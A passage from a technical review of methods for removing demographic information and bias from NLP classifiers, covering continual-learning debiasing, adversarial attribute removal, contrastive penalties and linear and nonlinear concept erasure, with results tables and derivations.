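The averages cover a wide range of results. With the contrastive debiaser, AAB ranges from 2.74 for the order age, gender, country, ethnicity to 6.42 for country, ethnicity, gender, age. Lin and colleagues point out that orders starting with country do worst, with a mean AAB of 5.03, against means of 4.12 to 4.18 for orders starting with the other attributes. They suggest that features linked to country matter a lot for recognising hate speech, so forgetting the debiasing for country is especially harmful. That may be right, but each mean covers only six orders, and those starting with country range from 2.87 to 6.42. All the runs used the same random seed, so the effect of order can't be separated from random variation between runs.

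Fairer orders also tend to produce less accurate classifiers. The six of the 24 orders that ended with accuracy below 82% have an average AAB of 3.25, compared with 4.73 for the other eighteen. There are exceptions, including the fairest order, which reached 84.35%, slightly above the mean. But part of the improvement in AAB seems to come with a general loss of accuracy, and AAB alone can't distinguish a classifier that treats people more equally from one that has become less likely to flag anything.

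To test whether the model forgets earlier repairs, Lin and colleagues define a measure called bias change:

BC = 1/(n − 1) · Σ (gap_i after the last stage − gap_i after stage i)

The sum runs over the attributes of all stages except the last, and n is the number of stages. A positive value means that gaps grew again after their own stage, and a negative value means that they kept shrinking. CLF scores −1.60, IDBR −0.61, and the three other methods between −1.10 and 0.00. CLF is best, as Lin and colleagues say, but on average none of the five methods shows any forgetting, the problem that the measure was meant to detect.

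A negative value is also odd if each stage repairs its own attribute. Why should the gender gap go on shrinking while the model works on age and country? Sorting the 24 sets of final gaps by the stage at which CLF dealt with each attribute makes the puzzle clearer:

| Final gap in | Dealt with first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Age | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
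| Country | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Ethnicity | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The last column has the highest figures on average, though not by much, and the age gap is largest when age is debiased last. If each stage reduced the gap in its own attribute and later stages partly undid this, the last column should have the lowest figures. The bias change score does not fit with later stages perfectly preserving the reduction either, although that could explain why the averages are so similar. For the attributes in the first three positions, the final gap averages 4.3 points, so a score of −1.60 implies that it was about 5.9 right after their own stages. That is close to the 6.17 of a model that went through all four stages with no debiaser. Most of the improvement therefore came later, while the debiaser was working on other attributes.

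The groups may overlap enough for one repair to help several attributes. Or the improvement may come from parts of the training unrelated to any particular attribute, such as the repeated training on hard tweets. Either way, the model doesn't appear to handle four separate biases one by one, as the idea of a "bias-specific" component implies it would.

### What the identifier can teach

s can become bias-specific only if predicting z forces information about bias into it. But Lin and colleagues formed the subsets at random, so a tweet in the age subset could just as well have landed in the gender subset, and its wording gives almost no clue to z. The network computes s from the text alone, so s can't contain more information about z than the text does. On new tweets drawn equally from each subset, even an ideal classifier would predict z correctly only about 25% of the time.

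During training, the identifier loss can still fall, for reasons unrelated to bias. One is that the model trains mostly on the current subset. Let each subset have N tweets. In the fourth stage, with 10% replay, the model sees N current tweets and 0.1N from each of the three earlier subsets. A classifier that ignores the tweet and always answers "stage 4" is right in

N / (N + 0.3N) = 76.9%

of cases. In the second stage the same trick scores 90.9%. And in Lin and colleagues' description, each stage begins with a phase that uses only the current subset. Every tweet then has the same identifier, and s need not contain anything for the prediction to be perfect.

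The choice of replay examples supplies a second clue. The memory holds only hard tweets, while the current subset holds easy and hard ones alike, so a tweet that looks easy must be current. Suppose that s recorded perfectly whether a tweet belongs to the hardest tenth of its subset. All the easy tweets, 0.9N of them, belong to stage 4. The hard ones consist of 0.1N from each of the four stages, so for these every identifier is equally likely. The best strategy gets all the easy tweets right and a quarter of the hard ones:

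(0.9N + 0.1N) / 1.3N = 76.9%

This is no better than always answering "stage 4", but the loss is lower because the classifier can be confident on the easy tweets and spread its probability over several answers on the hard ones. The uncertainty about z falls from 1.15 bits to 0.62. Encoding how hard a tweet is in s can therefore lower the loss even when the identifier classifier's accuracy does not change.

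Difficulty could be loosely related to bias if some group's tweets are harder for the model. But that signal would be weak and indirect, and much the same for all four attributes, because a hard tweet from the age subset looks like a hard tweet from the gender subset. Difficulty also depends on the correct label, which the network is not given, so s could record difficulty only roughly.

The third possibility is memorization. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and each subset has fewer than 6,000 tweets, which the model goes through five times per stage. It can therefore memorize that a particular tweet belongs to stage 2. This would lower the loss further, but it wouldn't help with new tweets, and it would fill s with details that identify individual texts.

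IDBR did not have this difficulty, because its tasks were different datasets. Real moderation data might fall in between. If a company collected tweets on gender in one year and tweets on country in the next, the two batches would also differ in news events and slang, so s could learn to encode information about the year.

More useful targets were available. At every stage, the adversarial and contrastive debiasers already receive the value of the current attribute for each author. Lin and colleagues could have trained s to predict that value, which would at least have put information about the attribute into it. (It would not have taken any out of g, for the reason that the two-number example at the start illustrates.)

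### What the ablation can and cannot settle

Lin and colleagues' main evidence for the split is an ablation that removes what they call bias information regularization.

| Debiaser | Version | AAB | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Full CLF | 4.88 | 83.85% |
| Adversarial | Without the regularization | 5.71 | 85.73% |
| Contrastive | Full CLF | 4.36 | 83.94% |
| Contrastive | Without the regularization | 5.32 | 83.66% |

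AAB rises by 0.83 and 0.96 points, so the module seems to make the classifier fairer. The paper gives three conflicting accounts of accuracy. According to the text, accuracy rose in both cases without the module, by 1.88 and 0.28 points. In the table, it rises by 1.88 points with the adversarial debiaser but falls by 0.28 with the contrastive one. According to the table's caption, performance got worse both times.

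With the contrastive debiaser, replaying hard tweets seems to account for about half of CLF's gain in fairness over ordinary replay and nearly all of its loss of accuracy. Ordinary replay has an AAB of 6.26 at 87.19% accuracy. CLF without the regularization has an AAB of 5.32 at 83.66%, and adding the regularization lowers AAB to 4.36 with little change in accuracy. With the adversarial debiaser, the regularization also contributes to the loss of accuracy.

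The gain from the regularization is also sensitive to tuning. Lin and colleagues tried about twenty combinations of α, σ and the replay share for the contrastive version of the full method. Its AAB ranged from 4.36 to 5.58, and they reported the best result. The ablated version's AAB of 5.32 falls within that range, and might have been better with settings tuned for training without the module.

Even a large and stable effect would be weak evidence of separation, because the ablation removes L_task, L_g and L_s together. The penalties alone could produce the whole improvement, because they keep the model's vectors close to what they were before each stage, which would help preserve any earlier repair, whether it lies in g, in s or in both. In IDBR's experiments, a single penalty on an undivided vector achieved most of what two separate penalties did. Since CLF gives its two penalties equal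 weight, they act much like a single penalty on g and s joined together.

Removing only L_task would show whether predicting the identifier helps. A more informative variant would keep the loss but shuffle the identifiers among the training tweets. If fairness stayed the same, the benefit could not come from what the identifiers mean. A third variant could replace the two extractors with one extractor and one penalty, which would show whether dividing the vector helps.

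These experiments would explain the gain in fairness, but only newly trained probes could show where the attributes are. The probes would have to predict each author's age, gender, country and ethnicity from g and s separately, on unseen tweets. If they can't predict an attribute from either, the debiaser has removed it from the whole representation instead of separating it. If they succeed on both, the attribute has leaked into g. Running the same probes on a model trained without L_task would show whether the identifier made any difference.

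One could then test whether the classifier's unfairness depends on s by replacing every tweet's s with the average s while keeping g unchanged. The gaps in false positives should shrink if s holds the information that causes them. Accuracy would probably drop too, because the classifier learned to use both components, so the test would also need a version with a new classifier trained on g alone.

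## Training an encoder to hide an author's demographics

Adversarial training, one of the debiasers that Lin and colleagues combined with CLF, targets leakage directly by training the encoder to make a classifier fail at predicting the attribute. If this works completely, nobody can recover the attribute from the vector, so the whole vector is a general component, with no separate attribute-specific component. Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on tweets and found that the classifier's failure during training did not reliably indicate how much could be recovered from the finished vectors.

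### Gradient reversal

Their network has three parts. An encoder B turns a tweet x into a vector h = B(x), a classifier c predicts the task label y from h, and an adversary adv predicts the attribute a from h. Training looks for a solution to

min over B and c, max over adv: L(c(h), y) − λ · L(adv(h), a)

where L is cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the adversarial term. The adversary affects only the last term, and it maximises the expression by making its own loss small, which means predicting the attribute well. The encoder and the classifier minimise the expression. The classifier can do this only by predicting y, while the encoder can also do it by raising the adversary's loss.

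A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets one training step update all three parts. The layer leaves h unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The same step therefore trains the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse.

Elazar and Goldberg used two tasks whose labels they could get automatically. These were the emoji-based sentiment task and predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after they had deleted the user names. They had 166,000 training tweets for race (in effect dialect) and 160,000 for gender and age, which came from a collection covering 436 users. They balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy on every label. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units.

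After the adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh probe with the same architecture and on the same tweets as the adversary. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race had fallen to 49.0%, but the fresh probe reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

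| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Fresh probe, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.5% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 71.5% | 81.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 60.1% | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, mostly about race. If the probe errs equally often in both directions, its answers contain roughly 0.06 bits of information about race at 64.5% accuracy and roughly 0.01 bits at 56.0%. The remaining leakage was spread unevenly across tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained a probe for each. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on the author's group for 946 of the 10,000 development tweets, and they were right about 776 of those (82%).

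### Larger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units. This never helped on sentiment and race, but it did help with gender and age. The best size was 8,000 units for gender, which lowered the fresh probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, and 500 units for age, which lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%.

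Raising λ had mixed effects too. On sentiment and race, a λ of 3 increased leakage to 60.2%, and a λ of 5 kept the classifier from learning the main task.

Training against several adversaries with different starting weights was somewhat more reliable. Five adversaries lowered the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race on the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the network could not learn the main task.

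These experiments used balanced data. When Elazar and Goldberg instead correlated race with sentiment in the training tweets, in proportions of 80 to 20, a newly trained probe predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Every larger adversary hid race less well than the standard one, with probe accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered probe accuracy to 58.6%, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

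### Why defeating the adversary is not enough

Information theory makes the gap between the adversary and the fresh probe less surprising. With cross-entropy measured in bits, no classifier that sees only h can have an average loss below the uncertainty about a that remains once h is known. That uncertainty is H(a) − I(h; a), where H(a) is the uncertainty beforehand, so

I(h; a) ≥ H(a) − L(adv(h), a)

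For a balanced attribute with two values, H(a) is 1 bit. An adversary that can only guess has a loss of 1 bit, so the inequality reduces to the mutual information being at least zero, which is always true. The adversary's loss thus gives a lower limit on the information in h, and adversarial training pushes that limit down. Training could also reduce the information itself if the adversary were always the best possible classifier for the current vectors. But a real adversary has limited capacity and improves gradually, so the encoder can also raise the adversary's loss by encoding the information in a form that the adversary's current weights don't detect.

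In an extreme case, h is a single number, +1 for one dialect and −1 for the other. Once the adversary learns that positive numbers mean the first dialect, the encoder can swap the signs and make every answer wrong. The adversary then learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs again, and over many rounds the adversary averages about 50% accuracy. If the encoder were frozen at any point, a probe trained on its vectors would still be right every time.

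The experiment's results fit this explanation, although its encoders did nothing this crude. The fresh probe had no more capacity than the adversary, but it had the advantage of training on vectors that had stopped changing. Adding adversaries also helped more consistently than enlarging one, which is expected if the encoder had to make several different classifiers fail at once.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether adversarial training had overfit, completely removing the attributes from the representations of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the attributes were still present even in the representations of tweets used for adversarial training.

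Rare words may cause some of the leakage. The tweets that the probes classified consistently contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed, and training seldom adjusts the network's vectors for such words. But when Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one network with the recurrent layer of another, most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer.

### Whether the probes work on new texts

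Elazar also co-authored a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which questions the results for gender and age. The team repeated the mention experiments and then applied the trained probes to texts from other collections. Without an adversary, the age probe was right on 67.9% of held-out tweets from the original collection, but on only 50.3% to 51.0% of blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. With an adversary, it reached 53.5% on the original collection and stayed near 50% elsewhere, except on blogs (55.1%). The gender probes scored between 48.3% and 52.6% on all the new collections, two of which consisted of tweets.

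Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that these correlations would not bias the model's decisions on new texts. They did not repeat the experiments on race, where the labels depend partly on wording and a probe might transfer better.

Their test is also limited because they trained the probes only on the original tweets. When such a probe fails on blogs, its rule does not carry over, but a probe trained on the blogs' vectors might still predict age or gender from them. A thorough test would therefore apply the old probe to new authors and also train a new probe on the vectors of their texts.

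### Replacing the adversary with pairs of texts

Colombo and colleagues removed the adversary from training. Their method, CLINIC, adds a penalty meant to reduce I(h; a | y), the information that h gives about the attribute once the task label is known. The penalty compares the vectors within each training batch and has no trainable weights of its own.

For each text i, CLINIC picks two sets of other texts from the batch. The positives, P, have the same task label as i and the opposite attribute value. The negatives, N, have a different task label. (In a variant called S2, the negatives must also share i's attribute value. The basic version is S1.) The penalty for text i is

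R_i = − (average over p in P of h_i · h_p / τ_p) + log (sum over n in N of exp(h_i · h_n / τ_n))

The dot product h_i · h_p is large when two vectors of a given length point in the same direction. The constants τ_p and τ_n set how strongly similarities count. The first term rewards similarity between texts with the same label but different attributes, and the second penalises similarity between texts with different labels.

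Suppose i is a happy tweet by a woman. Its one positive is a happy tweet by a man, and its one negative is a sad tweet by a woman. Let both constants be 0.5. If the encoder arranges tweets by mood, the dot products might be 0.9 with the positive and 0.1 with the negative, giving a penalty of −1.8 + 0.2 = −1.6. If it arranges them by gender, the dot products might be 0.1 and 0.9, giving a penalty of −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6. Training therefore mixes men's and women's vectors within each mood and moves the vectors for different moods apart.

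Colombo and colleagues support this loss with a theorem that gives a lower bound on what the two groups' vectors have in common, but it doesn't give an upper bound on leakage. A long vector could keep the attribute in a small component that hardly affects any dot product, so this method needs to be tested with a fresh probe as much as adversarial training does. Colombo and colleagues trained such a probe, with three hidden layers.

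They used the same sentiment and mention tweets, with race as the attribute, and reviews from the website Trustpilot, with age and gender as the attributes. They tested a recurrent encoder and several pre-trained ones, including BERT. The table shows the results for BERT on the tweets.

| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Race from fresh probe | Mention accuracy | Race from fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
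| Task loss only | 76.2% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversary | 74.8% | 72.7% | 82.6% | 74.6% |
| CLINIC (S1) | 73.5% | 58.3% | 81.6% | 52.0% |
| CLINIC (S2) | 75.1% | 69.4% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

On the mention task, S1 removed almost all the leakage that the probe could detect and lowered task accuracy by 1.1 points. S2 removed the last two points of leakage but lowered task accuracy by another 6.6. On sentiment, neither version brought the probe's accuracy close to 50%. BERT was also harder to control than the recurrent encoder. As Colombo and colleagues raised λ, leakage stayed high and then dropped suddenly, with few settings giving intermediate levels. The Trustpilot reviews were an easier test, since a probe reached only 52.0% to 53.8% before any debiasing, and CLINIC brought this down to 50.0%.

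With the recurrent encoder, S2 reduced leakage on the sentiment task from 73.2% to 50.0% and, more surprisingly, raised accuracy from 62.7% to 79.9%. Part of the increase may have come from moving texts with different sentiment labels apart, which also trains the encoder for the main task. But the accuracy is also higher than fine-tuned BERT's 76.2%, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

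CLINIC's lead over the adversary may be partly due to a weak baseline. With a recurrent encoder, Colombo and colleagues' implementation of the adversary had 70.2% leakage and 58.4% sentiment accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg got 56.0% leakage and 64.7% accuracy on tweets from the same corpus, though with a different encoder and a smaller probe.

CLINIC takes about 9% less time per pass through the data than adversarial training, but it needs large batches to supply enough pairs. With a smaller relative of BERT, sentiment accuracy was poor unless a batch held more than about 300 tweets.

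### Changing decisions without hiding the attribute

A classifier can treat groups equally even if its vectors reveal which group a person belongs to. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021) aimed for this in *Dynamically Disentangling Social Bias from Task-Oriented Representations with Adversarial Attack*. They argued that removing the attribute completely is hardly possible, and that it is enough to stop the classifier from using the attribute while it learns its task. They call this dynamic disentanglement, although the method does not produce two separate vectors.

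They first train a classifier to predict the attribute. For each training text, they then calculate how to change the word vectors, e, so as to raise that classifier's loss L_a as fast as possible, and take a step of length ε in that direction:

δ = ε · ∇L_a / ‖∇L_a‖, with the gradient taken with respect to e

The task classifier trains on e + δ instead of e. Its loss updates the whole network, while the attribute classifier's loss updates only that classifier's top layers. Adding δ weakens or even reverses the signs of race in each text, making them less useful for predicting sentiment.

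Wang and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates, meaning how much more often the classifier recognises a label in one group's texts than in the other's. In the training tweets, 80% of those in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The test tweets were balanced. The gap fell from 0.40 to 0.09, and accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. INLP, which erases the attribute from finished vectors, left a gap of 0.16 at 62% accuracy. Random changes of the same kind left a gap of 0.37, so the direction of the step matters. When the task was to predict people's occupations from their online biographies, the gap between women and men with a BERT encoder fell from 0.184 to 0.092, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.8%.

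These are good results for the classifier's behaviour, but they don't show how much the vectors still reveal. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of fresh probes, and they say that information about the attribute remains. Their evidence about the vectors is a t-SNE plot. They conclude from it that a straight boundary can no longer separate the vectors by race, but such a plot is no better evidence here than it was for IDBR.

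Iftimie and Zinn (2020, posted online in 2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, applied adversarial training to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Using tweets labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful, they compared gradient reversal with training the adversary and the encoder in alternating rounds. Neither method did much to reduce the disparity between the two dialects when the dialects had different mixes of these labels in the training data.

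When Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix, both methods reduced the share of tweets in African American English that the model wrongly labeled abusive from 10.7% to 8.6%. But the share it wrongly labeled hateful rose from 1.5% to 3.4% with gradient reversal and to 4.4% with alternating rounds.

They did not train a fresh probe. They report that accuracy at recognising dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but neither figure is much evidence about leakage. The accuracies for each dialect and overall imply that only about 18% of the test tweets were in African American English. If the dialect figures come from the same tweets, a classifier could score about 18% by always answering "African American English", and about 82% by always giving the other answer, without using the vectors.

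### Adversarial training without attribute labels

All of these methods need attribute labels for training, and many organisations do not have them. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) replaces the labels with a guess about which texts the model classifies using a shortcut. At every layer of the encoder, a small detector takes the hidden vector and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. The detector is not given the correct label, so if it still predicts success with high confidence, Yin and colleagues reason, the text probably contains some simple feature that the model relies on. They mark these texts as biased, along with those the model gets wrong. A second classifier at each layer is trained to distinguish marked texts from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make that classifier fail.

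On the tweet sentiment task with BERT, the gap in true positive rates between dialects fell from 0.243 to 0.137, while accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On the occupation task, the gap between women and men fell from 0.135 to 0.101, and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. Working at several layers seems important for this second task, where the gap was 0.128 without it.

The encoder learns to hide whether a text is marked, which is only indirectly related to its author's race or gender. Yin and colleagues did not train a new probe for either attribute. They report that before the adversarial phase, the detectors were right more than 79% of the time with BERT on sentiment, and they take this as support for the claim that the model uses shortcuts. But the main model is right on about 77% of test tweets, so a detector that always predicted the model was right might do almost as well.

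### Asking a language model for two vectors

In *Disentangling Biased Representations*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2025) again split the representation into two components, this time using prompts. They prompt a language model to answer in one word whether a sentence contains information related to race, gender, religion or other biases. The hidden vector from which the model would produce that word is the attribute-specific component s. They obtain the general component g in the same way, with a prompt for the core aspect of hatred in the sentence, or of how people feel about it. The attributes are mostly those of people mentioned in the text, not of its author.

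To make s and g independent, Qian and colleagues add an estimate of their mutual information to the task loss. A small network T gives a score to each pair of vectors, and the estimate is

Î(s; g) = average of T over true pairs − log (average of exp(T) over all combinations)

A true pair takes s and g from the same sentence, while the combinations also match the s of one sentence with the g of another. If T can give true pairs higher scores, s and g must depend on each other. But the estimate equals the true mutual information only with the best possible T, and is lower with any other. An encoder can therefore lower the estimate by producing s and g whose dependence the current T fails to detect, just as it can hide information from an adversary without removing it.

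Qian and colleagues tested six models, from BERT to versions of Llama and Qwen with about three billion parameters. They trained new classifiers on the frozen vectors to predict the task label, but did not test whether a new classifier could recover gender or race. Their results still show that s contains much more than the attribute. On hate speech, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from s alone was within 1.1 points of the score from g alone for five of the six models, and for GPT-2 the score from s was slightly higher. The gap was larger on sentiment for the two Qwen models, where s scored 5.3 and 12.2 points below g.

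To test fairness, the researchers swapped words such as "he" and "she" or "Christian" and "Muslim" and measured how much the F1 score changed. With the full method, it changed by at most 0.40 points. But the change was already below 0.4 points without the method in every case except a Llama model on sentiment, where the method reduced it from 0.92 to 0.40. The test set also included sentences with no words to swap, which makes any effect look smaller.

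## Erasing gender from finished representations

Erasure starts after training has ended. It leaves the network's weights alone and transforms the vector x that the network computes for a text, so that probes can no longer predict an attribute from it. If the transformation is a projection matrix P, it splits the vector into two parts:

x = Px + (I − P)x

The remainder g = Px is the general component, and the removed part s = (I − P)x is the attribute-specific one. Erasure leaves the original vectors fixed, whereas in adversarial training the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Erasure also works on vectors from a model that is too expensive to retrain.

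### Gender in professional biographies

The usual test is Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web and published in 2019. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and the person's gender, female or male, and the task is to predict the occupation. A widely used version contains 399,423 biographies. About 30% are of professors, and 53.7% are of men, so a probe that always predicts "male" is right 53.7% of the time.

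In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained probes on BERT's final vector for each biography. Before any erasure, these probes predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and occupation with 80.0%. The high accuracy for gender is unsurprising, since biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she".

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured gender information at every layer of BERT and several related encoders. This information declined and then rose across the layers, reaching its highest level in the final layer, whose output most classifiers use. They also found that debiasing methods sometimes increased the gender information in a model's vectors while making its outputs less biased.

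### What linear erasure removes

A linear classifier scores a vector x by a weighted sum, wᵀx. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains such a classifier to predict gender and then removes the direction w from every vector:

P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖²

INLP trains another classifier on the projected vectors, removes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the attribute. This can remove more information than necessary. In the earlier two-number example, h = (y + a, a), a classifier can predict the attribute a from the second number alone, so INLP removes that number first. A second classifier can still predict a from the remaining number, y + a, in 75% of cases, so INLP removes that number as well, and the task label y is lost.

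Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by removing a different direction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain the condition behind it. Let c = Cov(x, a) be the list of covariances between each number in x and the attribute. Linear classifiers can learn nothing about a from Px exactly when

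Pc = 0

For an attribute with two values, c points from the average vector of one group to the average vector of the other, so the condition means that women's and men's projected vectors have the same average. Many matrices satisfy it. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least on average. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x and has an inverse, and x is centred on its average, the formula for a two-valued attribute is

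P = I − c cᵀ Σ⁻¹ / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

The product cᵀΣ⁻¹x is the best linear least-squares estimate of a. LEACE computes this estimate for each biography and subtracts a multiple of c proportional to it. In the two-number example, c is proportional to (1, 1) and the estimate is the second number, a. LEACE subtracts (a, a) from (y + a, a), leaving (y, 0), which keeps y and removes a. In BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, LEACE removes one direction.

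After LEACE, "no linear probe can recover" gender in the sense that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vector and gives everyone the same probabilities. This guarantee holds for cross-entropy and squared error, among other losses. It is exact for the data used to calculate c and Σ, and approximate for new biographies.

### Keeping the covariance with the task

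LEACE keeps the whole vector as close as possible to the original and pays no attention to what the task needs. Suppose that women's biographies differ from men's in much the same direction as nurses' biographies differ from other people's. Removing gender then also removes some of what identifies nurses. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), adds a second condition to prevent this. With c_y = Cov(x, y) for the task label y, the matrix must satisfy

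Pc = 0 and Pc_y = c_y

SPLINCE uses the matrix that meets both conditions with the least change to the vectors. Such a matrix exists unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

SPLINCE's second condition can help only when the classifier's training penalises large weights or when the classifier stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions on either set of projected vectors. An invertible linear map connects the two sets, so neither contains linear information that the other lacks.

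With such a penalty, SPLINCE did better than LEACE at recognising professors' biographies when the training data strongly linked being a professor with being male. The frozen case arises in language models because retraining their output layer takes too much compute. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes, as with "plumber", but keep the effect of facts, as with "waitress". The table shows how a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he".

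| Model | Projection | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 means no effect, so both methods removed the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. But the factual effect became about 50% stronger than in the original model for Llama 2 7B and about 30% weaker for Llama 3 8B, so preserving the covariance with a label does not preserve how the model uses that label.

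### An attribute that linear erasure cannot see

Let the vector be x = (u, v), where u and v are each 0 or 1, equally often and independently. Let the attribute be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when u and v differ and 0 when they are equal:

| u | v | a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups have the average vector (½, ½), so c is zero. The vector already meets the condition for linear erasure, and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a = (u − v)², so a nonlinear probe predicts a correctly every time, and the mutual information between x and a is one bit.

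(A straight line can cut off the point (0, 0) from the other three and so classify 75% of cases correctly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the loss. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on these four points gives each of them a probability of 50%.)

Deleting v would remove the attribute completely, because u alone is unrelated to a. Deleting u would work equally well. If the task label is u, only deleting v is acceptable, but an erasure method that doesn't use information about the task provides no basis for choosing v over u. If the task needs both u and v, keeping the information it needs also reveals a. Nonlinear erasure can therefore substantially reduce task performance even when linear erasure doesn't reduce it at all.

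The problem also arises outside artificial examples. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that nonlinear probes readily recover attributes after linear erasure. One remedy is to add computed features before erasing. For a = u + v − 2uv, adding the product uv would be enough, because a is linear in u, v and uv. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only classifiers that are linear in the enlarged set of features. Other nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute.

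### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, requires the two groups' vectors to have the same distribution as well as the same average. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between groups:

MMD² = average k over pairs of women + average k over pairs of men − 2 · average k over mixed pairs

Here k(g, g′) = exp(−‖g − g′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With this choice of k, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are the same.

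The exclusive-or example shows what this adds. Two points drawn from different groups are always at distance 1. Two points drawn from the same group are identical half of the time and √2 apart otherwise. Writing q for exp(−1/2σ²),

MMD² = (1 + q²)/2 + (1 + q²)/2 − 2q = (1 − q)²

This is positive for every σ, so MMD detects the attribute that LEACE missed. After v is removed, each group contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, so MMD is zero.

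LEOPARD learns a matrix U with r columns, sets P = UUᵀ, and minimises

L = MMD² + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps the columns at right angles to each other and of length 1, so P is an orthogonal projection. r determines how many directions P keeps. Training with this loss alone had trouble removing strong linear signals, so the better version first applies a form of LEACE.

With 150 directions left after LEOPARD, probes (small neural networks from scikit-learn) predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy and occupation with 65.5%. With 50 directions, both figures were 54.1%. Among earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM left accuracy at 58.8% for gender and 55.6% for occupation, and KRaM left it at 56.4% and 51.4%. LEOPARD therefore looks better on accuracy. But Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how hard it is for a probe to learn gender, and on that measure FaRM and KRaM hid gender better.

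LEOPARD removes much more of the representation than LEACE does. It discarded 618 of 768 directions to bring gender accuracy down to 55.9%, and occupation accuracy fell by 14.5 points. The removed part therefore contained a lot of information about occupation and can hardly be called gender-specific. A projection can only drop whole directions, so it cannot remove a combination such as (u − v)² while keeping both u and v in some other form.

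### What nonlinear erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Its measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n texts is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K holds the similarity between every pair of vectors, L does the same for attribute values, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is high when texts with similar vectors tend to share the attribute. When the attribute has two values, as gender does here, HSIC equals MMD² times a constant, so Obliviator and LEOPARD have essentially the same objective. They differ in the transformations they allow and in how they preserve other information.

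In each round, a network turns the current vector xᵢ into a new vector g by minimising

L = HSIC(g, a) − τ · HSIC(g, x) − τᵢ · HSIC(g, xᵢ) − τ_y · HSIC(g, y)

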